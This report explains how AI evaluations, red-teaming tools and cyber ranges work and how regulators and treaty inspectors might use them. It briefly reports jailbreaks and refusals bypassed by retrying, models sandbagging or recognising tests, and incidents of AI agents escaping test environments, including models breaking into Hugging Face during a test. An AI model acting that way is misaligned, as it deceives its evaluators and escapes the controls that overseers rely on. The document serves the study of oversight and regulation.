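# Using AI developers' evaluations and red-teaming tools for regulation and treaty verification

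## What are these evaluations and tools, and who built them?

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which a tester gives an AI model a task or puts it in a situation, records what it does and scores the record. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run evaluations before they release a new model. So do some outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023 that often gets access to models before launch. The field is small. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, counts a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

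Developers need tests because nobody designs a model's abilities one by one. Abilities emerge as training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model does well on its training tasks. Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that developers therefore do not know what a system can do until they test it, and that they sometimes do not know even after testing.

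### What the tests look for

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get its best performance. A standard example from computer security is the capture-the-flag task, in which the tester hides a string of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks in AISI's collection. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

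A *propensity evaluation* measures what a model tends to do when the tester lets it choose. For example, AISI tests whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Because a model may be able to ruin an experiment but never do it, a capability result cannot replace a propensity result. Capability results are misleading if the model deliberately underperformed on the test or its developer made it underperform, which evaluators call *sandbagging*. If the model behaved well only because it recognised the test, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*, the propensity result is misleading.

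*Red teaming* is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are the protections around a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning abusive users. AISI's red-teamers look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. A *test of safeguards* uses such attacks to measure how well the safeguards hold up. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, though they still found a way through in every system they tested. These figures come from *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from DSIT, the government department to which AISI belongs. Some safeguards are much weaker. AISI's *How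 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards for a capability evaluation, because refusals would hide the ability they want to measure. Such an evaluation can show whether the model is able to attack a network, but it takes a separate test to show whether a customer could get it to do so.

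*Audit tooling* is software that runs tests, records transcripts, grades them or examines a model's internals. One example is Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic. In Petri, an "auditor" model holds long conversations with the model under test, playing the users and simulating the tools the model tries to use. A "judge" model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, flattery or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic estimates that a researcher can use Petri to check a hunch about a new model with only minutes of hands-on effort.

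### The parts of an evaluation

Six parts make up an evaluation, and a regulator might want to take over some of them and leave others with the developer.

The *task set* is the collection of problems or situations used in an evaluation. AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks contains 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty, ranging from technically minded novice to someone with ten or more years of experience. A task set loses much of its value once the answers reach the people who train the model. In a *held-out test*, the tester keeps the items away from the developer and out of the training data.

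The *harness* is the software around the model during the test. It supplies tools such as a command line, along with memory, instructions and a budget. Testers usually state the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In a common kind of harness, the model repeatedly writes out some reasoning, issues a command and reads the output. When the record of these steps grows too long for the model to take in, the harness can replace the older part with a summary.

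*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. It overlaps with the harness, because a restrictive harness makes a capable model look weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple elicitation methods on up to 12 models: bigger token budgets, automatic summaries and repeated chances to submit an answer. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the token budgets that published evaluations normally allow, and newer models usually scored higher at large budgets.

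AISI nonetheless caps its narrow cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over the years. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it. A regulator could use the capped scores to track a trend, but would get the wrong answer from them about whether the model can do the sixth task at all.

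The *grader* decides whether the model succeeded. For a capture-the-flag task, a short program can compare the string the model submits with the real flag, and anyone can rerun it and get the same result. Less clear-cut questions need judgement. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, McFadyen and colleagues had another language model mark each answer against criteria that physicians had written, and a model's marking is open to dispute.

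The *threshold* is the test result at which a rule starts to apply. Some rules instead use a *compute threshold*, which is based on the number of operations used to train a model. Applying it doesn't require testing the model.

The *report* comes last. Developers usually publish evaluation results in a "system card" that accompanies a new model, often with little detail. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on five benchmarks and found that 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score is due to the model or the set-up.

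### A worked example: "The Last Ones"

Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gave this as one reason the institute moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. He also criticised the public tasks as unrealistic and poor at representing defensive monitoring. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build AISI's ranges, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes thanks from the institute.

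"The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. It has Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, as well as other security software and a simple reason-and-act harness. Its goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps that AISI groups into nine milestones. The model has to map the network, exploit weak points, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take unfamiliar software apart to see how it works. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

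For the leading models, AISI makes ten attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A full run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85 at advertised prices. The harness notifies the model if it has finished the whole task but gives no hints about partial progress. AISI does record partial progress, and scores each model on both the number of attempts that completed the task and the average number of steps completed.

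In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later account.

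With only ten attempts, an exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes and from about 26% to 88% for 6, so these counts alone cannot establish that the later checkpoint was better. Stronger evidence comes from a second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier checkpoint could not complete and the later one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Even so, one success is enough to show that a model can complete a whole range, which is what matters for many safety questions.

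The network had no active defenders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

So AISI built harder cyber ranges. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

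This range also had limits that favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, automated protection ran without any human or AI response team, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money or a better harness might have improved the models' results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The range can still distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it can't show whether later models are better than those successors.

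### Where the tools came from

Much of this testing runs on Inspect, a framework that AISI wrote and open-sourced in May 2024. Inspect has separate components for datasets, solvers, tools and scorers, which correspond roughly to the task set, the harness with its elicitation, and the grader, so a tester can swap one part and keep the rest. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to AISI, Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.

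Inspect is still being actively developed. The package listing, AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), shows a release on 26 September 2026, with the institute as author. More than 240 people have contributed code. Its creator, JJ Allaire, has since founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit for AI evaluation that also lists Inspect among its tools. A government institute and a non-profit now both work on Inspect, and its licence lets anyone copy and change it.

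Petri came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for research sabotage. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Its stated reason is that outsiders are more likely to treat the results as neutral if no AI company controls the tool.

Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the model under test, so users can adjust each separately. It also has an add-on called Dish, which is meant to address evaluation awareness by running the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. The handover determines who maintains the code, but not who chooses the scenarios or which model acts as judge.

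METR, a research non-profit that began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, maintains a suite of mostly software tasks. Its best-known measure is the "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR runs the suite on its own platform, which it built on Inspect. The suite is running short of tasks hard enough to test the most capable models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that range.

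The developers' internal suites are the hardest to describe, because outsiders mostly see the results in system cards and little of the methods behind them. Each company maintains its own suite and can change it between models.

Besides tools, testers need a safe place to run untrusted code, a record of every call to a developer's model, and computers large enough to host models whose weights are public. AISI found that every serious team was building this infrastructure from scratch, and it has published its own methods as an "Engineering Playbook" with open code for some parts.

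### What developers use them for

Developers built or adopted these tests for their own decisions, mainly whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The large companies describe how they will make these decisions in *safety frameworks*, documents that match precautions to dangerous abilities. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

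In the common procedure that Barnett and Thiergart describe, the developer first works out how a model could cause serious harm, for example by helping someone break into a company's network. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity, and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the framework requires the developer to hold back the release or stop training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer treats it as probably safe in that respect, though the reliability of this inference depends heavily on how hard the testers tried.

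For models that do not exist yet, the developer looks for precursor abilities, which it expects to emerge before the dangerous one, and stops when they appear. This works only if the precursors appear early enough for someone to notice them before the dangerous ability emerges.

In practice, developers often restrict a model after testing rather than stop its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cyber abilities, the top level in its framework. OpenAI still released the model but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that developers usually test a model, make fixes, and test again before deciding whether to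 release it.

Under such a framework, the developer picks the threats, writes the tasks, sets the threshold, decides what follows and can rewrite the framework itself. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The tests can still be good, because a company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous has good reason to test it honestly. The tools are designed on the assumption that the tester wants to know.

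### Three new uses

A *licence* is permission from a public authority to train or release a model. Some laws already require developers to test their models, but a licence goes further because the developer cannot proceed until the authority agrees. Barnett and Thiergart propose a similar rule, under which development stops if an evaluation shows a high enough probability of danger or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result. Under a licence, the developer has a financial stake in the evaluation result, so the regulator needs to know that nobody rigged it.

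A *pause* is a halt to some defined part of AI development. It might cover all training above a compute threshold, or all further work on models that pass a capability threshold. A government could order one within its borders, or several companies could agree to one. An inspector checking a pause has to find out whether anyone is doing the forbidden work. Evaluations can help only with models the inspector can access, so they can't reveal a training run at an undeclared site.

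An *international agreement* is a set of limits that states promise one another to keep. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he hoped for a global agreement on AI and would put the subject at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency. Such an agreement needs *verification*, the process by which one party gains confidence that another is complying. In verification, one party, the *inspector*, examines the model or site of another, the *host*.

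The host will not want to hand over the weights of its best model, and the inspector will not want to reveal its test questions. If both sides trust the chip used for testing, they could run the tests inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the chip that runs only approved code and can sign a statement of what it ran.

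## Where do governments already rely on these tests?

By December 2026, what a government could do with an AI evaluation depended on its laws. Some governments could only read the developer's results, while others could run their own tests, keep a model off the market, or require the developer to test it. The European Union has given itself all of these powers but, as far as it has disclosed, has used them only to ask questions. The US Congress has passed no law on the safety of advanced models, yet the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its best models for almost three weeks in June 2026.

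### Reading what developers publish

California relies mostly on developers' own reports of their tests. Under SB 53, passed in 2025, large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part. The developer chooses the tests and either runs them with its own tools or hires someone else to run them. California can fine a company that breaks its published framework, but it cannot block a model because of a bad test result.

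In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the thinking behind the law. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. They argue that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and that a law that produces evidence helps legislators write better laws later. They also think California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

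New York and Illinois have followed California. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes a federal bill discussed below, lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related statutes on the safety of advanced models. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026).

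Two other California bills deal with who does the checking. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, from the same year, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Neither bill proposed that California run its own tests.

### Requiring developers to test

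The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. It puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones, which may pose "systemic risks" such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. These developers must evaluate their models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

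The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) will often require signatories to test to at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out a risk by simpler means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the chance of the model underperforming or deceiving its testers. Developers must match what a likely misuser could do, for example with better tools, more computation or further training. A developer that tested its model with a restrictive harness and reported the low score could therefore breach the Code, even if every number in its report were correct.

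Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if someone has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, so the exception for failing to find one could excuse many developers.

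Under this arrangement, developers do most of the testing themselves and find outside evaluators to do some more. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, can ask to see how the testing was done. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests covered safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

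Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon that the European Commission had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models, and had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Companies must report such incidents, and Virkkunen said they had sent reports but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

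Non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, made a similar complaint about test results in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

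### Running the test

The Commission already has the legal power to check for itself. It comes from Article 92 of the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Article 92* and in a more detailed regulation of July 2026, works roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office gathers information from the developer. Before asking for the model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.
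2. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It needs one of two grounds for an evaluation. Either the information it has is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's scientific panel is one possible trigger for a risk investigation.
3. The Commission issues a decision that requires access to the model. The decision gives the legal basis, the purpose, the technical means and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't defeat the evaluation by offering a very slow connection.
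4. The Commission's staff, or independent experts it has appointed, carry out the evaluation.
5. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission's access to a model may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to stop logging the Commission's work as far as necessary to protect the evaluation, since the logs could reveal the questions of a held-out test.

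The regulation also lets the Commission recruit experts through an open call, draw on a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges experts' independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with developers during at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The developer can object, giving reasons.

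These access rules do not limit the Commission to the developer's own tests. It can use a public framework such as Inspect, commission an outside evaluator or build its own tools, and it has begun to prepare for this. The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser and has a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is also working on its own secure test environments. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer for an extended period, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

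It is less clear how early the Commission can step in. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release, but some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official took a middle position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official's example was from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. On this reading, the Commission could not count on examining a dangerous model while it was still contained.

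In the UK, by contrast, AISI is not a regulator, and no statute lets it demand a model or block one. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no bill on advanced AI that might have changed this. Developers decide whether to give AISI access. When they do, it uses its own tasks and cyber ranges.

For a time, the voluntary route worked better. By May 2026, AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, while the Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without waiting for a legal demand. The comparison isn't quite fair to the EU, whose enforcement powers began only in August, but it shows that a developer can choose which governments get access to a model when none of them can compel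 the developer to provide it.

The US federal government also depends on developers' consent. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk, the order tells agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

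The obvious body for such work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency. CAISI develops evaluation methods and compares American models with foreign ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that CAISI has no authority to regulate. The foundation thinks this division of labour can work, with CAISI supplying methods that everyone respects and other officials handling licensing and enforcement.

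### Blocking a model

In the EU, an evaluation can lead to a model being blocked, but no particular score triggers this. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. It may also fine a developer, including for refusing access for an evaluation, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before issuing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

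If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. It does not have to complete an evaluation, so it can use the strongest power in the EU system without any new test result.

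The Commission had not announced any such order by December 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI and that the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers.

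The clearest case of a government stopping a model comes from the United States. In June 2026, the same month as the executive order that disclaimed any licensing, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions the suspension but gives no reason or legal basis for it, and does not refer to any test result. The episode is good evidence that the government can stop a model, but not that it uses evaluations to decide when to do so.

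### The rival bills in Congress

Several bills would give the federal government a more regular procedure. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced with bipartisan support on 23 July 2026, would rely on private verifiers. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would rely on the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers its own draft, as Politico reported in October.

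| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | When | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer tests; a licensed private verifier assesses the largest developers | Continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before release and after substantial changes, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment |
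| Anthropic's draft | The developer tests; independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, assess it | Periodically | The Commerce Department can ask a federal judge to halt the model |

The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It adds duties for "large" developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. They have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of whether they followed it. Each large developer identifies its own risk thresholds in its framework, although a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements.

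The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, to have an independent verification organisation. This organisation would go beyond the audit by judging whether the precautions are good enough, and would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems. To obtain a licence, it would have to submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it intends to use, and the Under Secretary could revoke the licence if technical change made those methods obsolete.

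The verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the verifier a reason to report problems in writing, even though the developer is its customer.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting 45 days or, after a written finding of imminent risk, a final order lasting 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer could release a model between two of the verifier's reports without a licence or anyone's permission.

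An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, assigned CAISI to license verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to fund CAISI heavily even if it doesn't license verifiers, so that verifiers can use its methods. Under the FRONTIER Act, the tools would still be mostly the developer's and the verifier's.

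Anthropic's draft is similar but gives the executive branch less power, because a judge would have to order the suspension. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both proposals would also limit how the federal government can stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency order. Anthropic's draft would bar every other department from suspending a model, a restriction in which Anthropic has an obvious interest after June.

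The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with deployment.

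That deadline is a serious weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a separate proposal for compulsory CAISI tests, which set a similar deadline and gave CAISI no power to block release. It concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. AISI's hardest cyber range took five months to design, build and secure, so an agency with 60 days would need its tests ready before the model arrived.

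Other proposals would give public bodies a larger role in testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test every model above a compute threshold before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that combines audits before release with continuous testing by government and independent experts, MeriTalk reported. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models.

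A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence". Its definition of the term includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the model down. The bill would also pause advanced development until Congress sets up a new agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That agency would probably need capability evaluations to decide which models fell under the ban.

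None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, with Trump still president. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's leading Democratic supporter, was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The reworked version would override only less strict state laws, so California's system could survive wherever it is stricter.

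### Should testing be compulsory?

Gottheimer argues for compulsory review because he thinks the government should examine powerful models before anyone deploys them and can't rely on being invited to do so. According to MeriTalk's report of a Washington event, he said outside testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

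The Trump administration has preferred voluntary pledges and executive orders, aiming to sustain an AI boom that technology leaders credit with driving the economy. Trump has dismissed calls to slow the technology down as "negative forces", according to CNA. Some supporters of regulation also worry about its burden on companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended the bill's focus on the biggest companies by saying it spares smaller ones "unnecessary federal red tape", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

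Ziosi and colleagues make a better argument for caution, which is that legislation could lock in bad rules. A test that Congress wrote into law this year could be useless by next year, since models already score near the maximum on several of the hardest tests. This is a reason not to fix the tests in a statute, but it does little to weaken the case for compulsory access. Article 92 already requires developers to give the Commission access to their models and lets the Commission decide how to examine them.

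## What can a test result prove to a regulator or an inspector?

A developer can act on a test result that proves very little. OpenAI, for example, has held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, and it did not have to prove to anyone that the model was dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its own safety standards.

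A test result that is good enough for a developer may be too weak for a regulator or an inspector. A regulator that refuses a licence has to give reasons that will survive a challenge from the developer's lawyers. An inspector who reports a breach of an international agreement has to convince other governments, while the accused government looks for an innocent explanation.

### Why success proves more than failure

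Evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If a model breaks into a test network and steals the data, it is able to do so, even if it fails in later attempts. A failure shows only that this model did not manage this task with the harness, budget and prompts the tester used.

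The main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In CyberSecEval 2, a published set of security tests, the model exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A regulator who had relied on the first figure would have badly underestimated the model's ability to exploit these bugs.

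A failed test may not even show which ability a model lacks. AISI's "Cooling Tower" range tests attacks on operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial processes. The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

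Propensity tests have the same problem. Testers sometimes use "honeypots", situations in which a model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can expose a badly behaved model but can't show that a model is well behaved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, is somewhat more optimistic. He told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of very long-term goals, but also that it is very difficult to make sure results hold outside the tested settings.

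*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that tests cannot yet show that a model lacks a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. More than 100 participants from 13 countries met in May 2026 to discuss this research agenda.

Barnett and Thiergart's rule is too strong if taken literally. Even without perfect elicitation, we know that a small language model from 2019 can't take over a corporate network, and when skilled testers repeatedly fail to get a model to do something, that is some evidence that it can't. The rule matters most for models close to a threshold, which are the ones regulators and developers will argue about.

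Successes can be disputed too. The tester has to rule out that the model remembered the answer from its training data or exploited a fault in the test. Even then, the developer can argue that the task differs from what the law forbids. If a rule prohibited models that can attack a bank, for example, the developer could argue that a success on the small, undefended network of "The Last Ones" doesn't show that the model can do so.

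### What ten failures prove

Statistics can measure part of this uncertainty. Suppose a model has the same chance of success, p, on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make such a run of failures only 5% likely:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails 10 attempts in a row, the upper limit on its success rate, at 95% confidence, is about 26%. After 100 straight failures, it is about 3%. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 straight failures. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so 299 attempts at that price would cost about $50,000, which a government can afford.

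A low upper limit on a model's success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If the model fails all 100 attempts in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts.

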